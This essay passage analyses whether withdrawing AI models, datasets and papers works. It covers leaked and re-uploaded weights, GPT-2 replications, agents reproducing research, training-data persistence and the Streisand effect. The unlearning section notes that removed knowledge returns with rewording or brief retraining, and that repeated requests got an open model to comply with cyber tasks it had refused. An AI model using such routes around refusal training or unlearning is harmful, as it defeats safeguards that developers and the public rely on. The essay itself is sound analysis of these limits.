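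Withdrawing a dataset also makes it harder to study. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), an audit of LAION's earlier and smaller collection, LAION-400M, found serious problems, but its authors opposed retraction. They had read the Princeton results and worried that outside researchers would lose access to the data, so they preferred a licence limiting its use outside research. That argument is reasonable for offensive captions and biased labels. It doesn't work for images that are illegal to possess, and it is weak for data that is dangerous if even one user ignores the licence.

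### Models that only the owner can run

Many companies never let anyone download their models. Users send questions to the company's computers and get back answers, so the company can end all use by switching the model off.

This kind of withdrawal is very effective, sometimes to users' dismay. *When the Model Retires* (2026) studied open-source programs that relied on such models and had to switch when the provider retired them. In four out of five cases, the developers switched only after the old model had stopped working. Nobody could keep a copy to fall back on.

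According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, sharing model weights is irreversible, and the developer can't be sure that users will install a corrected version. The three withdrawals below are very different, but the weights stayed available after each one.

### LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA, its first widely used language model, on 24 February 2023 and restricted the weights to researchers who applied and promised to use them only for non-commercial research. About a week later, somebody posted the weights as a torrent on the message board 4chan. People who download a torrent get the file in pieces from one another's computers, so no website holds a central copy that could be deleted.

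Meta sent takedown requests to GitHub and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, and continued to give LLaMA's weights to approved researchers. Within weeks, programmers had LLaMA running on ordinary laptops, and a group at Stanford had used it to train a chatbot called Alpaca. In July 2023 Meta released a successor, Llama 2, which almost anyone could download and use commercially.

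LLaMA was private in Conjecture's terms, and the group that had it grew with every approved application. Conjecture's arithmetic suggests that such a group won't keep a secret for long.

### WizardLM-2

A Microsoft team released the language model WizardLM-2 in April 2024 and deleted it from GitHub and Hugging Face a few hours later because the team had forgotten a required test for toxic output. Several people had already downloaded the weights and uploaded them again to both sites, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Android Authority noted that the team's own channel on Discord, a chat service, also appeared to link to a list of copies.

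Companies also kept copies. OctoAI, which rented out access to open models, had put WizardLM-2 on its servers almost as soon as it was released. After Microsoft withdrew the model, OctoAI kept it available, so customers could use it without downloading it, and published its own *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. This was arguably a sensible response, since the only problem Microsoft had named was a missing test.

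The developers promised to finish the test quickly and release the model again, according to teiss' *Microsoft pulls WizardLM-2 AI model due to missed toxicity testing*. But two years later, in June 2026, the WizardLM account on Hugging Face listed no public models. The official version was apparently still missing there, and anyone who wanted the model had to rely on a stranger's copy and trust that the stranger hadn't changed it.

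Microsoft withdrew the model because it had missed a step in its process, and nobody had shown that the model was dangerous. People who made copies may have felt they were rescuing a good model from bureaucracy. A warning of serious harm might have made some of them hesitate, though it would also have interested others.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5

In August 2024, Runway, a company that makes AI video tools, deleted the Hugging Face page where it had offered Stable Diffusion 1.5 for almost two years. It said it was retiring research models that it no longer maintained. A great deal of other software depended on the page, and programs that automatically downloaded the model from it stopped working.

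The interruption was short for people who had a copy of the model or knew where to find one. On 30 August, dn6, a Hugging Face user, posted instructions for affected programmers. Those with the model saved on their own computers could keep using it, and the others could change one line of code to fetch it from a different page. When another user asked for access to the deleted model in the forum thread *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, the reply pointed to a page with the same content.

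That page belongs to a volunteer account for old Stable Diffusion models. In November 2025 Hugging Face showed 2.36 million downloads for it, a figure that normally covers only the previous month. Many of these downloads come from programs that fetch the model each time they start, so the number of people involved was far smaller. Still, an image generator from 2022 was in heavy use more than a year after its owner deleted it.

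The deletion may have helped Runway in one way, because the company no longer had to host the model or answer for it. If that was all Runway wanted, the withdrawal succeeded.

### How often people delete models

Famous cases could be misleading, because people are more likely to save a famous model. In *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) looked more broadly, mapping how models on Hugging Face descend from one another, for instance when someone trains an existing model further on new data or compresses it to run on a smaller computer. Of the 33,870 models they identified as sources for others, 1,612 (nearly 5%) had been deleted. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone, 3,038 references to the deleted page remained.

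The researchers could identify these 1,612 deleted models because other models were still listed as derived from them, so in each case a derived model outlived the original. A model that its owner deleted before anyone had built on it would not appear in the data. There may be many of those, so the study can't be used to estimate how often a deletion succeeds completely. It also misses some failures, because fewer than 30% of the models on the site are listed with the model they came from.

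The effect of deleting a model also depends on what its surviving descendants contain. A compressed version is nearly the whole model and works without the original. An adapter is a small file that holds only the changes somebody made to a model, so it doesn't work without the original. Deleting the original breaks every adapter for anyone who can't find another copy. This gives the owner some leverage for a while, but it also gives thousands of people a reason to put a copy back online. Horwitz and colleagues add that existing methods can sometimes restore the weights of a deleted model.

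According to 0dev's unsigned post *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face*, Microsoft recently took down a family of image generators from the site, and users again responded by sharing copies and advising one another to back up the code. The post gives too little information to rely on for details.

### What decides whether removal works

*Time online* is only a rough guide to how many people took a copy, which matters more. People copied WizardLM-2 within a few hours because many were waiting for new language models and some download everything notable as soon as it appears. An unknown student's model might be online for a month without anyone saving it.

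Large file size does little to stop people from copying popular models. The larger version of WizardLM-2 had about 141 billion weights, which take up some 280 gigabytes at two bytes each, yet people with fast connections copied it in the hours it was available. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was much easier to save. A user named hyliu put Runway's files into a single 15.2-gigabyte archive and uploaded it as *sd1.5backup* to Hugging Face, which stored it for free. Size probably matters more for datasets with hundreds of millions of images, since few people can afford to store them, let alone offer them to others.

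*The number of downloads* matters because one person who uploads a copy is enough. The calculation is the reverse of Conjecture's. If each of *d* people who have the file independently uploads it again with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of them does so is

$$P = 1 - (1 - q)^d$$

If the probability *q* that a downloader would re-upload the file is one in a thousand, the chance that at least one does is about 10% after 100 downloads, 63% after 1,000 and over 99% after 5,000. This value of *q* is illustrative, since nobody has measured it. It is also unlikely to stay constant. Most people have no reason to upload a file that anyone can get from its owner, but the deletion gives them one. An owner who estimates *q* from how people behaved before the removal will therefore underestimate it.

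Derivatives of a model increase the number of files that its owner would have to find, and they draw users away from the original. Horwitz and colleagues found that, for half of the models with descendants, the descendants' combined downloads exceeded the model's own. Repackaging adds further copies. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study of models with their safeguards removed, found that other people had repackaged each original 2.4 times on average.

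After a release, the owner can influence cooperation from hosts more than any other factor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes removal by websites such as GitHub and Hugging Face as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. They may well give up if they have to find a working torrent, check that the file is genuine and set it up without instructions, but a skilled and determined person won't. Removal therefore helps most with dangers that come from large numbers of careless or mildly ill-intentioned people.

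Hosts don't always act quickly or consistently. Before Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5, someone asked Hugging Face to take it down in a discussion titled *Legal issue(s)*. The site knew of a possible dispute between Runway and Stability AI, another company behind the model, but only put a warning on the page while it waited for a formal legal request. In another case, it removed several models that imitated the Chinese president Xi Jinping singing but left up similar models of Joe Biden, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*. A co-founder of the site deleted one of the Xi models, saying that political uses broke the terms of some underlying software and that the site's rules forbid impersonation without consent.

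Once the first takedown requests were over, hosts had no evident reason to remove copies of the models in this section. Runway didn't own the volunteer page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and Hugging Face could see that millions of downloads depended on it. An owner with evidence of serious danger could make a stronger request, but it would do little unless it covered compressed versions and other derivatives as well as exact copies, and reached the hosts before someone made a torrent.

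## Knowledge that survives without the files

Even if an owner got every copy of a paper, its code and its model deleted, the many people who had read the paper would remember roughly how the method works, and some would have described it in their own papers. Other people would know only that somebody had got it to work. Anyone in either group might reach the same result without the withdrawn material, which is called rediscovery.

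How hard that is depends on what they are missing. The *idea* is what a reader could explain in a short conversation, such as training a very large network to predict the next word of ordinary web pages. The *recipe* is everything needed to carry out the idea: how to clean the data, which settings to use, and what results to expect at each stage. The *artefact* is the end result, such as a file of model weights.

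Deleting files restricts access to the artefact most, because nobody can memorise a billion numbers and people without a copy have to pay to make a new one. Deletion also makes the recipe somewhat harder to reproduce, since readers forget details and many papers leave some out. People who have already understood the idea lose almost nothing, although fewer newcomers may come across it.

Knowing that a method works is also useful by itself, because a team will then spend weeks debugging it when it might have dropped an unproven method after a day.

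### What OpenAI held back in 2019

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. It published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text. It withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce misleading news, spam and abuse.

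OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model anyway, but hoped to limit who could do so first and to gain time for discussion. It then released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November.

This put other researchers in roughly the position they would be in after a perfect withdrawal, even though OpenAI had never released the full model. They knew the idea, knew that it worked, and had part of the method.

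### Two students at Brown and one in Munich

Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues described in *OpenGPT-2* how two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the full-sized GPT-2 with no previous experience of language modelling. OpenAI's paper gave few details of how it had cleaned its data, and the students tried several times to contact its authors without success. So they collected their own text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, as OpenAI had done. They adapted the training code from Grover, a similar model from another research group, and barely changed its settings.

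They valued the computing at about $50,000, though Google provided it. Their model scored about as well as GPT-2 on most of the tests they tried. They released its weights before OpenAI released its own. They argued that withholding the weights achieved little because so many people could build a similar model, and that such models were the best tool for detecting machine-written text.

Grover shows why it is difficult to withdraw a published method. Its developers had written their own code for a closely related purpose, and that code supplied much of what OpenAI had withheld. If OpenAI had deleted its own paper that summer, Grover would still have been available.

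Connor Leahy made his own version of GPT-2 while he was an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he estimated that he had spent 200 hours and €600 to €800 on it, mostly in April and May. Google let him use its specialised chips for free, and the final training run took about a week. He announced that he would release the model on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

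Leahy published his argument for releasing it and read the replies. Three OpenAI researchers talked with him for an hour, which helped him understand their position but didn't persuade him. He changed his mind after a conversation with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. Leahy still stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2, but he now thought that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that researchers needed to get used to respecting each other's safety concerns before then. If people who delay a release get ridiculed or overtaken, nobody will want to delay one. He called his decision mostly symbolic.

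Leahy's copy of GPT-2 was poor. He gave the scores in an *Addendum*, where lower numbers mean better prediction. On a test called LAMBADA, his model scored 109.47 and GPT-2 scored 8.63. On a collection of Wikipedia articles, the scores were 43.79 and 18.67. He thought his model was probably no more dangerous than the smallest one OpenAI had released. He had at least as much hardware as OpenAI and had followed the paper as closely as he could, but small differences in the setup made a large difference to the result. Because of mistakes in his own testing, he didn't notice how weak the model was until OpenAI helped him establish it.

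Leahy still withheld his weights because he believed that the faults were easy to fix and that someone could save a good deal of computing by starting from the weights. But his training code and instructions for assembling the data were already public, and he left them online with the faults uncorrected. Two smaller models were also public, one of them slightly larger than the biggest that OpenAI had released by then.

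By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large. Capable groups therefore needed six months at most to replicate GPT-2. The public waited a little longer for a full-sized model, largely because the groups that had built one, or could have, chose not to release it. Hugging Face and the developers of Grover had adopted staged releases like OpenAI's. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far and conceded that motivated people could replicate such models without a release.

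### What the same work would cost now

Computing has become much cheaper since 2019, and a rough calculation shows by how much. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, meaning a word or part of a word. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text, which is perhaps 10 billion tokens. One pass through that text therefore takes about

$$6 \times (1.5 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{10} = 9 \times 10^{19}$$

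operations. If an Nvidia H100, a chip that many AI companies use for training, manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, this takes about 62 hours. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, price an hour on an H100 at $2, so one pass costs about $125 and ten passes cost about $1,250. That is a fortieth of the Brown students' figure. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three, and it leaves out failed runs and people's time.

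Hobby projects are in the same price range. The *'GPT-2' directory* on the writer Gwern's website lists "The Best ChatGPT That $100 Can Buy", a 2025 project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The project gives an idea of what a small budget can now buy, though it isn't a copy of GPT-2.

A lab that withdraws research on an expensive technique should expect the cost of repeating it to fall. Withdrawal therefore protects a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars for much longer than one that cost $50,000.

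### How far open models trail closed ones

GPT-2 is only one case, from a time when the field was much smaller. A more current clue to how long withholding delays others is the gap between closed models, which only their developers can run, and open ones, whose weights anyone can download. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open model had trailed the best closed one by an average of four months since January. It had previously found an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

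Epoch combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it measured the gap as the time since the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open model. This method favors open models, since they can qualify with a slightly lower score. When Epoch required a higher score, the gap grew to six months. The gap may be larger still, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading labs don't always release their most capable models.

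The gap also varies by task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) put recent open models four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026 and about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

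The delay of about half a year that these figures suggest is only a rough guide to the effect of withholding any single technique, because a developer can match a rival's score without learning the technique behind it. It might use more computing or better data, or train its model on the answers of the rival's model. Some techniques also hardly affect test scores, so one that halves the cost of training might spread widely before anyone saw its effect in a ranking.

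Individual cases also vary widely around the average. If a technique is the obvious next step, several labs may already be trying it and will have it within weeks whatever its discoverer does, while a stranger idea might not occur to anyone else for years. Most ideas look obvious to people who have already had them, so the owner is badly placed to judge which kind it has.

The gap also covers only open models. If a lab fears a closed competitor with a similar budget and staff, four months could be far too long an estimate, and outsiders can't check because neither company publishes its methods.

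For research that was once public, the delay has to be counted from publication, because competitors could have started work that day. An owner who withdraws the paper five months later can still delay people who missed it, but the most capable competitors may have nearly finished.

### AI agents that rebuild research from papers

Tests in which AI agents try to reproduce a paper's results give more direct evidence about individual pieces of research. They also matter because agents reduce the labour of reproducing results, and labour was Leahy's main contribution to his project.

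Salunkhe and colleagues tested agents on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a large AI conference. For each paper they chose one result in advance, usually from the least resource-intensive experiment that supported the main claim. The agent received the paper, any materials its authors had released, and a fixed amount of computing. A separate AI model checked the agent's logs and outputs rather than relying on the agent's report. Its verdicts mostly agreed with those of human graders.

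| What the authors had released | What the agent had to do | Papers reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | Run the experiment | 41% |
| Code and data | Train the model first | 27% |
| Data but no code | Write the code from the paper | 15% |

In this table, the best agent's success rate is a third lower without the weights and nearly two-thirds lower without the code. These differences may not show how much deleting the weights and then the code would hinder reproduction, because each row contains different papers, and research released without code may be harder to reproduce for other reasons. The agents also failed on most papers when they had everything they needed. They often gave up early, using on average only 29% of their computing allowance in failed attempts.

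The results probably understate what a determined person could do. Salunkhe and colleagues did not use the strongest models available, and each agent tried each paper once. A determined person could try repeatedly, use a better agent and step in when it got stuck. They also might not need to match the published result exactly. For papers with code and data but no weights, two of the four agents got at least a partial result about two-thirds of the time.

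People have done better than these agents without code. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a project by Raff (2019) that reproduced 162 of 255 papers, or 64%, without the authors' code. When code is available, recent models score close to the maximum on CORE-Bench, a test in which agents rerun released code that is known to work. Code makes reproduction much easier, so removing it is worthwhile if few people have copies, but a competent reader can still reproduce work without it.

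The agents' most common mistake, made in 63 of 400 runs, was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the numbers in the paper. Similarly, Leahy's faulty copy looked fine until somebody measured it properly. A person working from memory may not have the published numbers, and so may not realise that a rebuilt model is bad. Published results therefore help people rebuild a model, even though a lab deciding what to redact might consider them harmless.

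Hans and Bilionis (2026) are more optimistic about agents in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*. They wrote reusable instructions for replicating papers and released a coding agent's work on twelve case studies. Twelve cases can show that agents sometimes succeed, but not how often they would succeed with an arbitrary paper.

### Agents that had only the question

All these agents could read the paper. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, came closer to testing rediscovery. They gave agents the research questions from two papers not yet published, without the methods or findings. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for model use, further credit for experiments and full access to the web. The original authors then reviewed its work as if it were a conference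 submission.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors firmly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. A second attempt at one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways.

The two agents proposed directions that closely resembled the original authors', then tested them on small or artificial datasets, got negative results and moved on. Both dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. They were apparently quite good at coming up with the idea but bad at judging whether it deserved more effort.

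Someone who read a paper before it was withdrawn may remember which approach worked, which is the knowledge these agents lacked. An agent whose operator told it which approach had worked would have a reason to keep going after a bad first experiment. The study didn't test this, but a useful follow-up would give one group of agents only the question, and another group the question plus one sentence saying which approach succeeds. The difference between the groups' results would measure how much it helps to remember a result when nothing else from the paper is left.

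Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat the work with newer models. Their results so far support the view that independent rediscovery still needs human judgement, but relying on that for long would be unwise.

In some fields, a small hint is enough to work out what was withheld. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per attack. Firefox's developers had published only the fixes, but a fix shows where the weakness is. The task suits an AI agent because the agent can run an attack to see whether it works. An owner who redacts the dangerous part of a project and leaves the rest online may leave a similar hint.

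### Published text in training data

Language models can also learn from a paper before its owner withdraws it. Developers train them on huge collections of text from the web, books and research archives. The people who build these collections copy each document as it stands on a certain date, and often publish a fixed version of the collection for others to download. If the original paper later disappears, the copy stays in the collection unless someone removes it.

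*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (October 2026) found about 12,200 of 38,422 retracted papers in the peS2o collection. The share was higher in health and biology, at 48%. For 79% of a sample of the papers found, nothing in the collection warned of the retraction. The study was preregistered, so its author wrote down the methods and expected results of each step before running it.

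Sébastien Gracia, the sole author, co-founded a company that develops the measurement tool he used, so he has a commercial interest in the problem looking serious. An AI model, Claude, did the readings and classifications, and people reviewed only a few examples, none of them retracted papers. The method for matching papers by title and year failed its first check, with 25 of 30 matches correct when the study usually required 27. Gracia kept the method, checked 150 new matches, found 145 correct, and adjusted the total accordingly. The estimate is probably about right, but an independent recount would make it more convincing.

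Journals had retracted these papers mainly for reasons such as errors, fake peer review, manipulated images and plagiarism, rather than danger. The builders of a collection might respond differently if asked to remove a paper that could help someone cause serious harm. The result shows what happens by default, when a withdrawal notice exists but nobody acts on it.

A paper's presence in a training collection also doesn't prove that a model can explain the method. In another part of the study, Gracia asked five models 59 questions about EU laws whose official texts had contained errors. In 57% of the answers, the models gave neither the wrong version nor the corrected one. He also expected a model trained on a large collection of legal texts to prefer the errors more strongly than the model it was built from, but he did not find this. Models tend to be bad at recalling facts that appear rarely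 in their training data. A model is much more likely to recall a method that hundreds of papers discuss than one that appeared once in an obscure preprint.

Labelling the correction helps if the problem is an error. When Gracia showed the models both versions of a legal passage, with dates and a note marking the correction, the four larger models chose correctly at least 99% of the time.

### Removing knowledge from a trained model

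The surest way to remove a paper from a model is to retrain the model without it. Retraining a large model is very expensive, and the developer also has to find every other document that explains the same method.

Researchers have therefore developed cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, which adjust a finished model so that it no longer shows particular knowledge. These can work well on the questions the developer thought to test, but researchers have repeatedly found that the knowledge often remains in some form. Rewording a question can bring it out, and so can brief further training, sometimes on text that doesn't contain the missing facts. Unlearning can also damage related knowledge that the developer wanted to keep, because a model doesn't store one paper's contents in a separate place.

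Anyone who has the weights can do that further training. Similarly, AISI says that training a model to refuse harmful requests is often easy to reverse if the model is open. In AISI's tests, the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused cyber tasks, but repeating the request a few times was enough to get it to comply.

Unlearning is more useful in a closed model, because users can't retrain it privately and the company can watch for suspicious requests and block some answers. But a user who has kept the withdrawn paper can paste it into the conversation and ask for help, and a sufficiently capable model can provide it without having learned the method in training.

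Excluding dangerous documents from training data seems harder to reverse than removing their effects after training. An owner who withdraws a paper could ask AI developers to exclude it and the papers that explain it when they train their next models. The request would have to name the material, and developers could not apply it to open models that people have already downloaded.

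## The Streisand effect: when removal draws attention

An owner who asks AI developers to leave a paper out of their training data has to tell them which paper. Deleting a repository similarly identifies it to anyone who notices it is missing. If enough people then look for copies, the removal increases the audience it was supposed to reduce, an outcome known as the Streisand effect.

The Streisand effect is named after the singer Barbra Streisand, who in 2003 sued the photographer Kenneth Adelman for $50 million over an aerial picture that showed her house in Malibu. The picture was one of 12,000 on a website that documented erosion along the California coast. Jansen and Martin (2015), in *The Streisand Effect and Censorship Backfire*, report that people had downloaded it six times before the lawsuit, and that her lawyers accounted for two of those. People then downloaded it more than 420,000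 times within a month, though other accounts give that figure for visits to the website. The court dismissed her case. Mike Masnick, who founded the blog Techdirt, coined the name in 2005 while writing about a beach resort that had objected to seeing its name on a website of urinal photographs.

### How a removal attracts attention

People rarely bother to remove something worthless, so a removal suggests that the item matters. A removal by an AI lab is especially informative because the lab usually understands its own research better than outsiders do.

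Someone who wants to do harm has many possible methods to choose from, most of which would fail. Anything that shows which ones experts worry about shortens the search, even if every method is already published. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this an attention hazard in *Information Hazards* (2011). In a 1999 memo, for example, Ayman al-Zawahiri of al-Qaeda wrote that his group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Bostrom also warned that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can lead an adversary to infer that it is valuable.

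Conjecture applied the same reasoning to techniques for training neural networks faster, and wanted to hide even its interest in published ones. Withdrawing a paper on such a technique could reveal more than using the technique would. A lab might use a technique because it is fashionable, but it would seldom withdraw a paper as dangerous unless it thought the technique worked.

A removal can also make news for reasons unrelated to the content. In 2009 Trafigura, a commodities trader, obtained a British court order that stopped *The Guardian* from reporting a question in Parliament about the dumping of toxic waste in Ivory Coast, or even mentioning that the order existed. *The Guardian* announced that it could not report something in Parliament, Twitter users worked out overnight what it was, and Trafigura gave up trying to block the report by midday. Many of those users presumably cared about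 press freedom and had never heard of the waste.

Others make copies as a protest. When the US government pressed internet companies to cut off WikiLeaks in 2010, activists set up hundreds of websites with the same content. People who do this may not have read the material or have any use for it.

Anger at censorship draws in people who had no interest in the content. Bradshaw (2020), in *Exploring the Streisand Effect*, points out that angry people are more likely to read, remember and share a story, and that some will seek out information just to spite whoever tried to control them. But anger can also damage the censor without spreading the information much further. In 2012 a Scottish council banned nine-year-old Martha Payne from photographing her school lunches for her blog, then reversed the ban after a public outcry. The blog had already received 3 million hits in two months, so Bradshaw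 suspects that the ban did more to harm the council's reputation than to spread the information.

In most of these cases, someone tried to silence someone else. A lab that deletes its own paper isn't silencing anyone, so it should provoke less anger, although the deletion still signals that the paper matters. Bradshaw treats conspicuous secrecy about one's own information as a related but separate problem, because there is no conflict between a censor and a target. The distinction no longer applies once the lab demands that other people delete their copies, as Anthropic did after the Claude Code leak.

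### How much a removal reveals

*The Streisand effect* (Hagenbach and Koessler, 2017) formally models censorship as a signal. In the model, a picture of a celebrity is already available, and only she knows whether it is embarrassing or harmless. The public sees whether she censors it and searches harder if it expects something embarrassing. Censorship makes the picture harder to find but also gives people a reason to search harder.

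According to Bradshaw's summary, a fully rational celebrity in this model never falls into the Streisand effect, because she considers the public's reaction before acting. She can still misjudge something else, such as how visible her action is. A celebrity who forgets that censorship sends a signal will censor too often. Bradshaw found the model rather contrived, and it differs greatly from the case of a lab with thousands of readers who know different things. Still, it identifies a specific mistake: using the number of people looking for an item before its removal to estimate how many will look for it afterward.

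Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how strong the signal can be. Suppose that 1% of a lab's repositories contain a dangerous method. The lab removes half of the dangerous ones, and 2% of the harmless ones for ordinary reasons such as tidying up. When an outsider sees a removal, the probability that the repository was dangerous becomes

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.5}{0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.02} \approx 0.20$$

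so it rises from 1% to 20%. If the lab removed 20% of its harmless repositories, the same observation would raise it only to about 2.5%. These numbers are invented, but they show why one deletion by a lab that never deletes anything is much more revealing than one of many.

A stronger signal doesn't necessarily mean a larger audience. If *N* people look for an item and a share *s* of them find it, the removal increases the number who find it only if

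$$N_{after} \times s_{after} > N_{before} \times s_{before}$$

Streisand's lawsuit left the photograph online, so the share of people who looked for it and found it did not fall, and any extra interest increased the audience. If a removal instead cuts that share from 90% to 30%, the owner is worse off only if more than three times as many people look.

This comparison treats all readers alike, but an owner worried about danger can't. Removing a paper might turn away a thousand students who would have skimmed it but attract five people who want to misuse it. That could well increase the risk, even though fewer people would read the paper.

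### Banned books in American libraries

The best evidence that removal can increase readership comes from libraries. *Book Bans in American Libraries* (Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues, 2025) studied books that US school districts and public libraries had withdrawn, many of them about race, gender or sexuality. A library supplier provided monthly loan counts for each title in 38 states from January 2021 to June 2022.

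The researchers focused on the 25 most frequently banned titles, each banned more than five times. They compared these with 349 books on other subjects that people had borrowed about as often before the bans. In the six months after a title's first ban, its loans rose by about 12% relative to the comparison books. Loans rose by about 11% even in states without any bans, and the books also sold better on Amazon.

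The whole increase came from books by less experienced authors. A ban made no measurable difference to authors who had already written many books, presumably because readers had heard of them. Titles that were highly visible on Twitter gained much more than the rest. Both results suggest that the bans acted as advertising, which helps little-known products most. A conspicuous removal may therefore draw more new readers to an obscure paper than to a famous one, whose likely readers have already found it.

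But for the 443 of the 468 banned books that were outside the top 25, the estimated nationwide increase in loans was about 1%, too small to distinguish from zero. Schools and libraries had withdrawn most of these only in batches of eight or more, so each title got little attention. Each additional ban of the same title added roughly 2% to its loans.

The 12% figure is also open to some doubt, because the researchers chose the 25 titles by how often libraries banned them over the whole period, including after the first ban. A book that was becoming well known anyway might have attracted both more borrowers and more bans. Loans of the banned and comparison books had followed similar trends before the first ban, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

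The data also combines all the libraries in a state, so it can't show what happened in the ones that imposed the bans. Borrowing there may well have fallen. Everyone else could still get the book from a nearby library or a shop, so *s* hardly changed for most readers. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues caution that a national ban might have a different effect. Their result is most relevant to a withdrawal that leaves plenty of copies that are easy to get, such as deleting a popular repository with hundreds of public forks.

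### China's block of Instagram

On 29 September 2014, three days after large protests began in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram on the mainland. The political scientists William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts studied the consequences in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018). They collected 419,279 Instagram posts tagged with a location in mainland China. After the block, anyone posting from there needed a virtual private network (VPN), which gets around such blocks by routing the connection through another country.

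The block reduced the average number of people in the sample who posted on Instagram each day by nearly half, from 6,368 to 3,376, so this wasn't a Streisand effect. But the other 53% continued, and many of them had apparently just learned how to evade censorship. One VPN app rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth among the most downloaded iPhone apps in China.

With a VPN, these people could also reach everything else the government had blocked. New Twitter accounts from mainland China rose by more than 600% on the day of the block, although the government had blocked Twitter since 2009. Chinese-language Wikipedia pages blocked on the mainland, on subjects such as human rights and the Tiananmen Square crackdown, received about 160,000 extra views. Most of the new Twitter users had come for entertainment, and nearly 80% of the accounts they first followed belonged to celebrities, artists or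 athletes. Within a couple of days, they were discussing Hong Kong's politics about as much as existing users.

Hobbs and Roberts called this a gateway effect. They considered whether the protests had caused it, but Twitter use had not jumped during the first two days of protest, and it did not jump in Hong Kong at all. Some of the change lasted. When the dissident Liu Xiaobo died in 2017, the people discussing him on Twitter included about three times as many who had joined in the week after the block as normal sign-up rates would predict.

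Withdrawing an AI model could have a similar effect. Someone who wants a deleted image generator may learn to use torrents or join a chat group where people exchange models, and then find models there that the main websites would have refused to host. The withdrawal might therefore reduce use of the deleted model but increase use of more dangerous ones.

### Evidence that small obstacles work

The Chinese data also shows how effective a block can be in ordinary times. Hobbs and Roberts estimated that, before China blocked Instagram, about 0.026% of mainland internet users posted on Twitter on a given day. In Hong Kong, where Twitter wasn't blocked, the figure was about 1.7%, 65 times as high. Yet VPNs were not especially hard to get on the mainland, and the government didn't punish people for using them. The two populations differ in other ways, so the block may not explain the whole gap,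 but it probably explains most of it.

Roberts calls such obstacles friction. In an interview with Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, she said that most internet users are impatient, so making information slightly harder to reach can greatly change what they read. An article from the Open Technology Fund, which supports tools for evading censorship, also notes that obstacles have large effects without making anything impossible to find. Friction works best when nobody notices it. People may blame a slow page on a bad connection, but a notice that the government has blocked it gives them a reason to look for the information elsewhere. Roberts's experiments suggest that obvious censorship can backfire.

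In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Nearly half never used it, and those who did spent almost no time on foreign news websites. Access alone therefore had little effect on what the students knew about politically sensitive subjects.

Some students also received temporary encouragement to read the foreign press, including quizzes with prizes for answers they could find there. They began reading it regularly and continued after the quizzes ended, and their knowledge and political opinions changed substantially. They already had access to the news but had not known that they would value it.

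These findings suggest that a quiet removal can work even if copies survive. Most people who would have come across a paper while browsing won't search for it once it is gone, because they don't know what they are missing. News coverage of the removal could have the same effect as Chen and Yang's quizzes, by convincing them that the paper is worth reading. Events outside the owner's control can also create demand. *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) found that the pandemic led people to seek information about the crisis, which also exposed them to unrelated material the government wanted hidden. Similarly, a competitor's surprising result might renew interest in a forgotten paper.

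However, the people an AI lab would worry about most are more patient than the users in these studies. An engineer whose employer would save millions of dollars by training models faster can easily spend a week looking for a method.

### Removals that nobody remembers

Lists of famous backfires leave out the removals that worked. Jansen and Martin recognised this problem in their own collection of cases, which had "no control group". Ten spectacular backfires could come from twelve removals or from a million. Jansen and Martin believed that powerful organisations usually succeed in suppressing information, and that the exceptions are memorable because they are surprising.

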